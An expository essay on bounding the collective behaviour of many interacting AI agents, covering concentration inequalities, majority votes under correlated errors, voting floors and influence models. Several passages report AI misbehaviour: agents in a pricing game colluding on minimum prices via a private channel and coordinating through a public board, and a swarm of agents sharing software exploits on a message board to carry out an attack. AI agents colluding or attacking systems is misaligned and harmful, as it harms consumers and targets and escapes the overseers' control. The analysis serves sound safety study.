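# Bounding the collective behaviour of many interacting AI agents with shared biases

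## Why a crowd of unpredictable agents can be predictable

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions to complete a task. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, with tools such as a web browser and some memory of its earlier steps. Companies increasingly run agents in groups, partly because software is easy to copy. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer can spread the large cost of training one system over millions of copies. They add that developers still build and test these systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact.

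A single agent can be hard to predict because language models normally choose their words partly by chance. An agent may handle a refund request correctly one day and mishandle an identical request the next. For many purposes, the individual case matters less than an aggregate outcome, a quantity that depends on the whole population, such as the number of failed tasks in a day, the result of a majority vote, or the price in a market where agents trade. For example, insurers cannot tell which houses will burn next year, but they can forecast the number of claims well enough to set a premium.

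A guarantee about a population names an event, such as "at least 100 of these 1,000 agents fail today", gives a limit on its probability, and lists the assumptions under which that limit holds. With AI agents, most of the trouble comes from the common assumption that the agents are independent, meaning that knowing what some agents did doesn't help you predict what the others will do.

### A bound for independent agents

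Concentration bounds are upper limits on the probability that a total or an average strays from its expected value by a given amount. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published one of the most widely used in 1963. Let each of n independent agents produce a number Xᵢ that always lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, let S be the sum of these numbers, and let E[S] be its expected value. For any t greater than zero, as Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, writes it out,

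P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

To count failures, let Xᵢ be 1 if agent i fails and 0 if it succeeds. Every range bᵢ − aᵢ is then 1, so the sum in the denominator is n.

If 1,000 independent agents each fail 5% of the time, the expected number of failures is 50. For at least 10% of them to fail, the count must reach 100, which exceeds the expectation by t = 50. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the probability of this of exp(−2 × 50² / 1,000) = exp(−5), or about 0.7%. The actual probability is below one in a billion. The bound is loose here because it uses only the range of each variable and doesn't account for the low failure rate.

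The limit depends heavily on the number of agents. For 100 agents with the same failure rate, the same calculation gives a limit of about 61% on the chance that a tenth of them fail, which is too high to be of much use. For 10,000 agents, the exponent is −50 and the limit is practically zero.

Now drop independence and keep everything else. Suppose the 1,000 agents run on one model with one set of instructions, and that they all fail together or all succeed together. Each agent still fails 5% of the time, and the expected number of failures is still 50. But the count on any given day is either 0 or 1,000, so the chance that 10% or more fail is 5%, some seven times the limit that Hoeffding's inequality gives under independence. Adding agents does not lower it. Tests of one agent at a time would find the same 5% failure rate in both populations and could not tell them apart. (Bounds that hold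 without independence do exist, and they are weaker.)

### Majority votes

The best-known result on votes is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists its assumptions. There are exactly two options, every voter picks one, and the majority decides. All voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently of one another and of any outside influence. Under these assumptions, if the number of voters is odd, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

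If three voters are each independently right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 51.2% and exactly two are right with probability 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such voters, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

Adding two voters to a group of three improves its accuracy through close votes, since the extra voters can change the result only if the first three split two to one. Suppose each voter is independently right 80% of the time. The first three are then wrong by a single vote 9.6% of the time, and the extra voters correct the result if both are right, which happens 64% of the time. The first three are right by a single vote 38.4% of the time, and this result is reversed only if both extra voters are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. The corrections add 6.1 percentage points to the group's accuracy, and the reversals subtract 1.5.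 If each voter were right only 40% of the time, accuracy would instead fall from 35% with three voters to 32% with five.

Developers already use this reasoning when they ask a model the same question many times and keep the most common answer, or when they ask a panel of models to judge a piece of work. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that a majority of 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, is right more than 99.999% of the time. They also warn that when advisers make similar errors, a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it looks. If the three voters above are independent, a unanimous verdict is right about 98% of the time. If they always err together, every verdict is unanimous but only 80% are right, so the second and third voters add no information.

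### Independence, correlation and conditional independence

Real groups usually fall between those extremes, and the error correlation ρ measures where they fall. It runs from 0, when two agents' errors are unrelated, to 1, when the agents always err together. If two agents have the same failure rate p, the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed is p + ρ(1 − p). At p = 5%, that chance is 5% when ρ = 0, but a correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 14.5%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 52.5%.

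Opinions can be correlated overall but conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent once their common causes are fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, imagine a court in which sunny weather makes every juror see the good in the defendant. The jurors' opinions are correlated even if they never speak to each other, because one juror saying "innocent" is evidence that the sun is out, and therefore that the next juror will say "innocent" too. But someone who already knows the weather, and everything else that influences more than one juror, learns nothing further about the second juror's opinion from the first's.

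A single variable, the shared factor, can represent everything a group of agents has in common, such as the model, its training data, the instructions and that day's inputs. In the example of the 1,000 agents that fail together, the shared factor takes a bad value on 5% of days.

### Shared causes, influence and coordination

The weather in the courtroom is a shared cause that can correlate the jurors' votes without any contact between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes can be statistically dependent even when nobody's vote affects anybody else's. For example, a secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but misleading evidence that they have all read can still sway them in the same direction.

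Separate AI agents can make very similar choices. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) records daily Buy and Sell calls on 24 large US-listed stocks by three models from different companies, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which did not communicate. When all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously chose Buy 97.0% of the time in a calm market and 95.6% of the time after a market fall. The record covers nine months of one market, mostly technology stocks, so the exact percentages may not apply to other assets. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes similar behaviour among copies of one model. In one experiment, 30 agents came online together to build a game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code exactly the same name.

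Independence also fails when one agent's action influences another's. A traveller in an unfamiliar town picks the busier of two restaurants, which makes it busier still for the next traveller, and a few early diners may determine where everyone eats. Holding the shared factor fixed does not restore independence here, because information passes directly from one diner to the next. Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of many AI assistants, each with a different user, that draw on one online service with a cap on requests. Each assistant's requests leave less capacity for the others.

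Deliberate coordination goes further than influence, because the agents settle on a joint plan. Two petrol station owners who agree over the phone to keep their prices up are coordinating, whereas an owner who only reads the other's sign and matches it is being influenced. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game, each with the same wholesale cost and the task of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. An observer therefore could not have told from the prices alone which mechanism was responsible. Someone who wants to restore competition needs to know, because closing a private channel does not stop agents from matching prices through a public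 board.

### Scatter and lean

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting errors, gives the usual conditions for a wise crowd: the forecasters' errors must be approximately independent and also unbiased. Averaging reduces the effect of independent errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share.

Suppose a factory sets 100 kitchen scales to read 20 grams too high, and each scale also has its own independent random error, typically about 10 grams either way. Averaging 100 readings of the same bag of flour cuts the random part to about 1 gram, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Averaging a million scales would give a very precise answer, but it would still be 20 grams too high. A shared bias in AI agents, meaning a common tendency to lean or err in the same direction, acts like the factory setting.

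A shared bias is easy to see when models pick random numbers, because no answer is better than any other. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the exact probability that language models assign to each number when a user asks for a random one. For the range 1 to 10, the number 7 was the most likely answer in 28 of the 33 set-ups with instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests. One small Google model, asked for a number from 1 to 30 and made to begin its reply with "Answer:", gave 17 a probability of 1.000 to three decimal places. The answers from a thousand copies of this model would average about 17 with almost no variation, whereas the average would be about 15.5 if every number were equally likely. Ansari also compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning, and in all 15 the tuned version was further from making every number equally likely.

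A far weaker bias can still decide what a population does. Suppose each agent independently chooses between options A and B, with a 51% chance of choosing A. This preference would be hard to notice from watching even fifty agents. But A wins the majority about 74% of the time among 1,001 agents and about 98% of the time among 10,001. Among 100,001, the chance that B wins is less than one in a billion. The majority's choice is then almost perfectly predictable, although each agent's choice is close to a coin toss. The same mathematics underlies Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that each voter is more likely to choose the right option. Here A may be the worse option, in which case a larger population is more likely to choose badly.

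The agents in this example lean but are still independent, because the 51% is fixed. When the right answer changes from case to case, a shared lean also makes the agents' errors correlated. Models that always answer Buy, for example, are right together when the stock rises and wrong together when it falls. This is how three separate models in Zhang's record came to have an error correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% that Zhang calculates for independent voters of the same accuracy. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that correlated errors reduce a group's effective number of agents (the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much) and can leave a voting floor, an error rate that remains however many agents are added.

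### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theoretical bound holds for any agents that meet its assumptions, including agents nobody has built yet. Theory can also quantify the effect of departing from those assumptions. Karge considers 100 agents choosing among five options, where the average agent is 30 percentage points more likely to approve the right option than any other. Each agent has a 10% chance of following an outside opinion leader, who is right half the time. The theorem then guarantees only a 48% probability of a correct result, whereas the same formula gives about 96% with no leader. Mathematics cannot supply the 10% figure, so Karge argues that safety claims based on majority votes need a way to measure correlation.

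Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, can supply such numbers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote may have scored lower than the best model partly because it counted weak and strong models equally. Because a benchmark tests each model separately, it can reveal shared causes but not influence or coordination.

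Measuring influence requires experiments that change one condition and hold the rest fixed. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decide whether to share a political post after seeing how many of their contacts have shared it. They first measured a single agent's response, with 200 queries for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers. The agent almost never shared the post when 2 of 10 contacts had, but did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Predictions from these measurements closely matched the behaviour of the full networks, whereas predictions that ignored the number of contacts were inaccurate. This is good evidence that testing agents individually can be enough to forecast a population's behaviour, provided the tests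 reproduce what the agents will see around them. However, the evidence comes from one small model whose agents had no memory of earlier decisions, and deployed agents often have one.

Of these sources, only incident reports cover agents outside a planned test of their group behaviour. They can prove that a behaviour is possible. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that carried out an attack by sharing exploits (ways to break into software) on a message board. The foundation knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm, but the available records may not show every attempt. Incident reports also rarely include a count of comparable groups of agents in which nothing went wrong, and without that count we can't calculate a failure rate to use in a bound.

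## Theory: what a shared bias does to averages and votes

Agents can depend on one another in many ways, so calculating a bound requires a simple model of that dependence. The usual model treats the shared factor, S, as a random variable whose value on each case sets the probability p(S) that an agent is right. Given that value, each agent succeeds or fails independently of the others. The average of p(S) over all cases is p, the accuracy that tests of a single agent would measure.

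The error correlation follows from how much p(S) varies. Let Xᵢ be 1 if agent i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two agents are both right on a given case with probability p(S)², so their covariance is the average of p(S)² minus p², which is the variance of p(S). Dividing by the variance of one agent's result, p(1 − p), gives

ρ = Var(p(S)) / [p(1 − p)].

If the agents' accuracy is the same on every case, ρ is 0. If the agents are either all correct or all wrong on each case, p(S) is always 1 or 0, and ρ is 1.

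*Odds Law* notes that, by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, any infinite population with interchangeable members can be described by this model. Members are interchangeable if swapping their labels changes no probability. This describes copies of one model with the same instructions fairly well, but it is a poor description of a team with specialised roles. Krishna Ladha applied de Finetti's theorem to juries in 1993. According to the review in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026), he showed that a majority can still outperform a single voter under broad conditions, but by less as the correlation rises.

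### Averages and the effective number of agents

Let each agent's result have variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n results then contains n variance terms of σ² each and n(n − 1) covariance terms of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

Adding agents shrinks only the last term, so the variance approaches ρσ² instead of zero. Independent agents would match this variance if there were

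n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

of them. This is the effective number of agents, and it can never exceed 1/ρ.

For 1,000 agents with ρ = 0.05, the effective number is about 20, and another 1,000 agents would raise it by only 0.2. If each of the original 1,000 fails 5% of the time, as in the earlier example, the daily count of failures typically varies by about 7 either side of 50 when the agents are independent. With ρ = 0.05, it varies by about 49, so a day with 100 failures is not unusual. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same calculation to panels of language models that grade other models' answers, and reports that nine judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

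The formula also applies to numerical estimates. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) consider agents that each estimate a quantity with mean squared error v and send the estimate to a central agent. Noise from imperfect messages averages out as the group grows, but the error of the average cannot fall below ρv.

Their result assumes that the estimates are right on average. If all the agents share a constant bias b, the mean squared error becomes b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. A constant bias does not affect ρ, because correlation measures how agents vary together around their own average. The kitchen scales in the previous section had zero correlation but were still 20 grams out. Someone who measures only the correlation between numerical estimates can therefore miss the larger source of error.

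Arranging agents in a hierarchy, where small teams average their estimates and pass the result up, doesn't remove a factor that all the agents share. If the teams are equal in size and no message is distorted, the average of the team averages equals the average of all the agents. Liu and colleagues get a more favourable formula, in which error shrinks with each level until message noise stops it, but they assume that the correlation between neighbouring results is the same at every level. If the whole population shared a factor, that correlation would rise from level to level, because averaging reduces the individual errors and leaves the shared one.

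The effect of a shared bias therefore depends on how many agents share it. Suppose 1,000 agents consist of 100 separate clusters, each with 10 perfect copies. Within a cluster ρ is 1, but the average over all pairs is only 0.009 and the effective number of agents is 100. Adding new clusters raises that number without limit, but adding copies to the existing clusters doesn't change it. Braha and de Aguiar cite a general 2017 theorem by Marcus Pivato, which similarly shows that large groups can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows.

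### The voting floor

A majority vote discards the size of the winning margin, so the variance of the average doesn't settle how often it fails. Fix the shared factor at one value. The agents are now independent, and the law of large numbers applies: as the group grows, the fraction that is right settles at p(S). If p(S) is above one half, the majority is almost certain to be right. If it is below one half, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. Averaging over the values of S gives the voting floor,

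error of an endless majority = P(p(S) < ½),

provided that p(S) is never exactly one half.

*Odds Law* describes two consequences of this result. If the shared factor makes some cases harder but never pushes accuracy below one half, adding voters can still make the majority as reliable as desired, and correlation only slows the improvement. If the factor pushes accuracy below one half on some cases, adding voters makes the majority more likely to get those cases wrong.

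The error correlation alone doesn't determine the floor on a majority vote's error. Suppose two groups have members who are each right 80% of the time. In the steady group, each member's accuracy is 90% on two-thirds of cases and 60% on the rest. In the brittle group, it is 85% on eight-ninths of cases and 40% on the rest. The variance of p(S) is 0.02 in both groups, which gives an error correlation of 0.125. Yet the floor is zero for the steady group and one-ninth (about 11%) for the brittle group.

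| Number of voters | Independent voters | Steady group | Brittle group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.4% | 87.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 89.1% |
| Endless | 100% | 100% | 88.9% |

The table gives the probability that the majority is right. The brittle group does better with three or five voters, so a trial with small panels would favour the group that fails in large ones. The brittle group's accuracy peaks at 11 voters and then declines, because small panels sometimes get the hard cases right by luck, which large panels almost never do.

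Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove, under premises they regard as defensible, that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". The brittle group's decline conflicts with that result, so the group must violate at least one of the premises. Kaniovski (2008) found that enlarging a positively correlated jury can reduce its accuracy until it reaches a certain size, after which adding members improves it.

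The effective number of agents is a poor guide here too. At ρ = 0.125 it cannot exceed 8 for either the steady or the brittle group. Seven independent voters with 80% accuracy would decide wrongly 3.3% of the time, and nine would do so 2.0% of the time, neither of which is close to 0 or 11%.

### What correlations between pairs can guarantee

Pairwise correlations still limit how bad a vote can be. Ladha proved this in 1992, and Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate the theorem. Let p̄ be the voters' average accuracy, let d = n(p̄ − ½) be the expected number of correct votes beyond half, and let V be the variance of the number of correct votes. If p̄ is above one half, then

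P(majority is right) ≥ d² / (V + d²).

The formula doesn't require voters to be interchangeable or equally accurate, and it doesn't use correlations among three or more voters. For an infinitely large group with 80% average accuracy and ρ = 0.125, the majority's error is at most about 18%. This limit can't be improved without more information. A group that is 87% accurate on nine-elevenths of cases and just under 50% accurate on the rest has the same average accuracy and correlation, and its error floor is 18%. The measured values p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.125 are therefore compatible with any floor from 0 to 18%.

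For small correlations the bound can be far too cautious. For 101 independent voters with 80% accuracy, it allows an error of 1.7%, when the actual error is below one in a billion. Negative correlation, where one voter's mistake makes another's less likely, lowers V and so strengthens the guarantee. Arrhenius and Markström give an extreme case, in which the smallest possible majority, chosen at random, is right every time. The number of correct votes then never varies, so V is zero and the theorem guarantees a correct decision, even though each voter in a large group is right barely more than half the time.

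A sufficiently high correlation does prove that a floor exists. If p(S) always stays between 50% and 100%, it can vary only so much, and the error correlation can be at most (p − ½)/p, or 0.375 when the average accuracy p is 0.8. If interchangeable agents with 80% accuracy have a higher correlation than that, a majority of them must sometimes be wrong together, however many vote.

When accuracy is near one half, a small change in correlation can matter a great deal, as with the opinion leader described earlier. Karge expresses this model of influence in terms of covariance and correlation, so that results about leaders can be compared with results about correlated votes. Suppose each agent copies one outside source on some fraction of its votes and judges independently on the rest, and that the source and the independent judgments are each right 80% of the time. Two votes are then correlated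 only when both agents copy, so the correlation ρ is the square of the copying rate.

If agents copy 35% of the time, the correlation ρ is 0.12. When the source is wrong, 65% of agents judge for themselves and 80% of those are right, so 52% of all votes are correct. The majority vote of a large enough population is therefore still right. If agents copy 40% of the time, ρ is 0.16 and only 48% of votes are correct when the source is wrong. The majority vote is then wrong whenever the source is, which is 20% of the time, so it is no more accurate than one agent. Distinguishing 0.12 from 0.16 would require a quite precise measurement of the correlation.

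### A bell-shaped shared factor

Calculating a single number for the floor requires assuming a shape for the distribution of p(S). The most common assumption comes from the Vasicek model, which credit risk analysts use to estimate how many loans will default together in a bad economy. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) applies the model to votes.

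Each agent has a hidden score on each case,

Zᵢ = √λ W + √(1 − λ) εᵢ,

where W is common to all the agents and εᵢ belongs to agent i. All of these are independent draws from the standard bell curve. The agent is right if its score is no higher than Φ⁻¹(p), the point below which a fraction p of the bell curve lies. (Φ is the function that turns a point on the curve into the fraction lying below it.) The number λ is the latent correlation, meaning the correlation between two agents' hidden scores.

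In a very large group the individual terms cancel out, and half of the agents have a score below √λ W. The majority is therefore wrong when √λ W exceeds Φ⁻¹(p), and the probability of this is

voting floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √λ).

The floor is positive for every λ above zero because W is assumed to follow a bell curve, which has unbounded tails, so W is occasionally extreme enough to mislead most of the agents. Positive correlation alone does not guarantee a floor, since the agents in the steady group are positively correlated and have none.

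Latent correlation is higher than the correlation between observed errors, because turning a score into a right or wrong answer discards information. At 80% accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.24 corresponds to an observed one of about 0.13, and 0.85 to about 0.62. The two are easy to confuse (*Odds Law* uses one letter for both), and putting the observed correlation into the formula makes voting look safer than it is. When the latent correlation is 0.24, the floor is 4.3%, but using the observed 0.13 would give about 1%.

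### Measured correlations and the best threshold

Li and Hai estimated latent correlations from 174,384 votes by 28 language models. The models had to approve or reject items with known answers: 400 factual claims with evidence, 400 solutions to mathematics problems, 357 short programs and 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Half of the mathematics solutions had a planted arithmetic error, and 157 of the programs had a planted bug. Each model voted four times on each item, three of them with randomness in its choice of words.

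Repeated votes by one model were close to copies, with a median latent correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes hardly reduced the loss. Among openly available models from different families, the middle 90% of correlation estimates ran from 0.24 to 0.85. The section on measurement covers how these figures vary across benchmarks. For agents with 80% accuracy, the formula above implies that the majority's error rate would be at least 4.3% at the low end of that range and 18.1% at the high end, however many agents vote. Those limits are 21% and 90% of a single agent's error rate.

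These percentages assume a committee of equally accurate, equally correlated members and a bell-shaped shared factor. The larger value is safer to rely on because an observed correlation of 0.62 at 80% accuracy requires some positive floor whatever the distribution, though the size of that floor still depends on the bell-curve assumption.

Real committees drawn from the same votes also gained little from size. When Li and Hai enlarged random committees from 3 to 25 members, a combined measure of wrong approvals and wrong rejections fell from 0.245 to 0.194 on factual claims and from 0.527 to 0.458 on programs. On mathematics it rose from 0.895 to 0.921. Many of the smaller models were close to chance on that task, so extra members added little information.

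A committee can require anything from a single approval to unanimous approval before it accepts a proposal. Requiring unanimity blocks more bad proposals than a simple majority does, but it also rejects more good ones. The best threshold depends on how common bad proposals are and on how harmful it is to accept a bad proposal compared with rejecting a good one. If accepting a bad proposal becomes more harmful, the best threshold stays the same or becomes stricter.

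Correlation weakens both the rule that requires unanimous approval and the rule that accepts on one approval. If five agents each approve 25% of bad proposals and decide independently, all five approve a bad proposal only 0.1% of the time. As their correlation approaches 1, that figure rises towards 25%, at which point the four extra reviewers add no protection. Accepting on one approval also loses its advantage, because when one agent overlooks a good proposal, the rest tend to overlook it too.

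Li and Hai allow the correlation to differ between good and bad proposals, which can make a unanimous vote weaker evidence of a good proposal than a split vote. Suppose nine agents each approve a good proposal 75% of the time, independently. Suppose also that 5% of bad proposals have a flaw that fools every agent, and that each agent independently approves the other bad proposals 25% of the time. An eight-to-one vote in favour is then about 2,300 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one. A unanimous vote is only 1.5 times as likely, because nearly all unanimous approvals of bad proposals come from the shared flaw. These numbers are deliberately extreme, but Li and Hai find a milder reversal in their bell-curve model when correlation is higher on bad proposals. If the two correlations are equal in that model, more approvals are always stronger evidence.

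To see whether this matters in practice, they estimated accuracies and correlations on half of the items and chose thresholds for use on the other half. The average loss, which weights the two kinds of mistake by seriousness, was 60.25 with a simple majority. It fell to 52.50 when they used these weights to choose thresholds but assumed independence, and to 50.77 when they also used the measured correlations. The thresholds chosen with and without the correlations differed in 41% of cases. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the weights to choose thresholds, which requires no correlation data. Committees made of repeated votes by one model improved by only about 2% over a simple majority.

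Models that approve or reject nearly everything give no usable correlation estimate, and more than three-quarters of the committees' correlation tables needed numerical adjustment to be mathematically consistent. Even so, predictions based on the full tables explained 97% of the variation in loss on the unseen items, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independence. The unseen items came from the same four benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well the estimates would transfer to other work.

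Li and Hai prove that, in their model, no rule that uses only the votes, including a better threshold, can bring the error of a growing committee to zero when votes are positively correlated on both good and bad proposals. At the correlations they measured for open models, an infinitely large committee using the best threshold would still have 68% to 94% of a single agent's average loss. Reducing the loss further would require information beyond the votes, such as a test of the program under review.

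### An argument that correlation hardly matters

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reaches a far more optimistic conclusion. Its system splits a task into small actions, has several agents carry out each action, groups similar answers and keeps an answer from the largest group. The paper states that 11 agents with a 5% error rate each can tolerate an error correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the system's goal of at most 3.4 errors per million actions, a standard that Motorola introduced in manufacturing.

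They model correlation as an all-or-nothing mixture. With probability ρ, all the agents act as one and are wrong together with probability e, the error rate of a single agent. Otherwise they are independent, and their majority is wrong with probability Q. The system's error rate is therefore

(1 − ρ)Q + ρe.

Call the target T. Requiring the error rate to be at most T and solving for ρ gives

ρ ≤ (T − Q) / (e − Q).

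The published formula for the highest tolerable correlation ρ, (e − T)/(e − Q), gives 1 − ρ instead of ρ. A tolerance close to zero therefore appears close to one.

Even if the 11 agents in the example were independent, with e = 5% their majority would be wrong 5.8 times per million, which exceeds the target of 3.4. No positive correlation is therefore tolerable, yet the published formula gives a tolerable correlation slightly above 1, which is impossible. Patel and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that an error rate of 5% calls for 13 agents.

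Thirteen independent agents meet the target, with 1.03 errors per million. The target allows 2.4 more, and a correlation of ρ adds about 50,000ρ, so the highest tolerable correlation is about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families and call it well below the tolerance. By their equation, however, it produces about 4,000 errors per million. That is about a twelfth of a single agent's error rate but more than a thousand times the target, and adding agents would not reduce it. They put the correlation between repeated runs of one model at about 0.4, which would produce about 20,000 errors per million.

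Liu and colleagues use the same mixture to analyse votes, and it is a reasonable model of agents that occasionally all fail together. Patel and colleagues, however, present it as an upper bound on the vote's error for any agents with a given pairwise correlation, and the brittle group is a counterexample. For three voters with 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.125, the majority is wrong 11.6% of the time under the mixture and 12.6% of the time in the brittle group.

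The floor at ρ = 0.08 and a 5% error rate also depends on the shape of the shared factor. A bell-shaped factor gives about 600 errors per million, while Ladha's theorem allows up to 18,000. If the shared factor never pushes accuracy below one half, the floor is zero and enough agents could reach the target. To claim 3.4 errors per million, a developer would therefore need evidence about the rare cases where most agents fail together, which a correlation averaged over ordinary cases can't provide.

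The reported error rates are not such evidence. Patel and colleagues evaluated the system on invoice processing, customer support and contract analysis, and they list 3.4 errors per million among the results. They explain in an appendix that the rates follow from the binomial formula, which assumes independent agents. They also give 3.4 per million for 13 agents there, but the formula yields 1.03. They acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias all the agents share.

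## Theory: what happens when agents influence one another

When agents influence one another, fixing the shared factor no longer makes them independent. Bounds on the population's behaviour still exist if this influence is weak enough. If it is too strong, even agents with no common cause can behave as though they had one.

### A bound for weakly dependent agents

*Concentration of Measure without Independence* (Kontorovich and Raginsky, 2016) describes the principle behind such bounds. If a quantity depends on many weakly dependent variables, and no single variable affects it much, it will usually be close to its expected value. One agent can change a failure count by at most 1, so the principle applies to that count if the agents are only weakly dependent.

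The influence of agent j on agent i, written aᵢⱼ, is the most that changing only what agent j does can change the probability of anything agent i might do. The table of these numbers for all pairs is the Dobrushin influence matrix, A, named after the mathematician Roland Dobrushin. Row i adds up to the total influence of the other agents on agent i, and column j adds up to the total influence of agent j on the others. Dobrushin's condition is that every row total is below 1.

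Chatterjee (2005), in *Concentration Inequalities with Exchangeable Pairs*, turns a condition of this kind into an explicit bound. Let f be the aggregate outcome and let cᵢ be the most that agent i alone can change it. Let ‖A‖ be the norm of the matrix, a measure of the overall strength of influence that is at most a if every row and column total is at most a. If ‖A‖ is below 1, then for any t greater than zero

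P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(1 − ‖A‖)t² / Σcᵢ²).

Suppose 10,000 agents each fail 5% of the time, so the expected number of failures is 500. If the total influence is 0.5, the chance that the actual number differs from 500 by at least 500 is at most about 7 in a million. If the total influence is 0.9, the bound rises to 16%, and at 1 the theorem gives no guarantee.

Chatterjee's bound is weaker than Hoeffding's inequality even when agents don't influence each other, because its exponent is then only half as large. Kontorovich and Raginsky derive a bound that avoids this loss. When every row and column total equals a, their exponent for a failure count is −2(1 − a)²t²/n, which matches Hoeffding's at a = 0. Their bound is tighter than Chatterjee's when a is below 0.5 and looser when a is above 0.5.

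Weak total influence is enough because chain reactions die out. Suppose the total influence is a and one agent changes its action by accident. On average, at most a other agents change their actions as a direct result, at most a² more change in response to those, and so on. The whole chain involves at most

1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a)

agents, which is 2 agents when a = 0.5 and 10 when a = 0.9. An accident therefore moves the total by a limited amount however large the population is, and many unrelated accidents largely cancel out. When a reaches 1 the sum has no limit, so a single accident could spread through everyone. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning when they ask whether each infected person infects fewer than one other.

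The condition covers agents that avoid each other as well as agents that imitate each other. Suppose every agent must book one of k time slots on a machine, and no agent may choose the same slot as any of its r neighbours in a network. Chatterjee analyses this as a graph colouring problem. If all clash-free timetables are equally likely, one neighbour's influence is at most 1/(k − r), so the total influence of all r neighbours is at most r/(k − r). This is below 1 when there are more than twice as many slots as neighbours. With 50 slots and 10 neighbours, the total is at most 0.25. Among 10,000 agents, a given slot is then expected to receive 2% of the bookings, and the chance that it receives 5% or more is at most about 0.2%.

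The influences are hard to establish for AI agents because each aᵢⱼ is a worst case over every situation an agent could face, including situations that no test has produced. An agent that ignores its neighbours in ordinary conditions but copies them in an emergency has a high influence score, and ordinary tests would miss it. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a population that fails it may still be predictable.

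### A population that follows its majority

The Curie–Weiss model is simple enough to show what happens on both sides of the limit. It is named after the physicists Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss and began as a description of magnets, but researchers also use it for voters who tend to vote like those around them (Kirsch, 2019, *The Curie-Weiss model*).

Each of n agents holds one of two opinions, +1 or −1, and m is the average opinion. An even split gives m = 0, and unanimity gives m = 1 or −1. The agents reconsider one at a time, and each chooses +1 with probability

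½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero. The number β is the majority force, a term from De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, who found that this curve fits most of the language models they tested.

Suppose 60% of the agents currently hold opinion +1, so m = 0.2. If β = 0.9, the next agent chooses +1 with probability 58.9%, which is less than 60%, and the population drifts back towards an even split. If β = 1.2, the probability is 61.8%, and the majority grows.

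The influence matrix also puts the boundary at β = 1, where spontaneous agreement begins. When one agent switches opinion, m changes by 2/n. The steepest slope of the probability curve is β/2, so the switch changes any other agent's probability by at most β/n. The total influence of the n − 1 other agents on each agent is therefore about β, so the guarantee stops holding at β = 1.

**Below 1.** Kirsch proves that as the population grows, m follows a bell curve around zero with variance

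1/[n(1 − β)],

compared with 1/n for independent agents. Influence has multiplied the variance by 1/(1 − β), which is 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.9. In terms of the effective number of agents, a population of 10,000 at β = 0.9 varies as much as 1,000 independent agents would.

Unlike the loss from a shared factor, this loss does not cap the effective number of agents. The correlation between two agents is about β/[(1 − β)n], so it shrinks as the population grows, and the effective number, n(1 − β), keeps rising. For 10,000 agents at β = 0.9, the correlation is only 0.0009. Detecting it would take over a million observations of one pair, even though it makes the variance of the total ten times larger.

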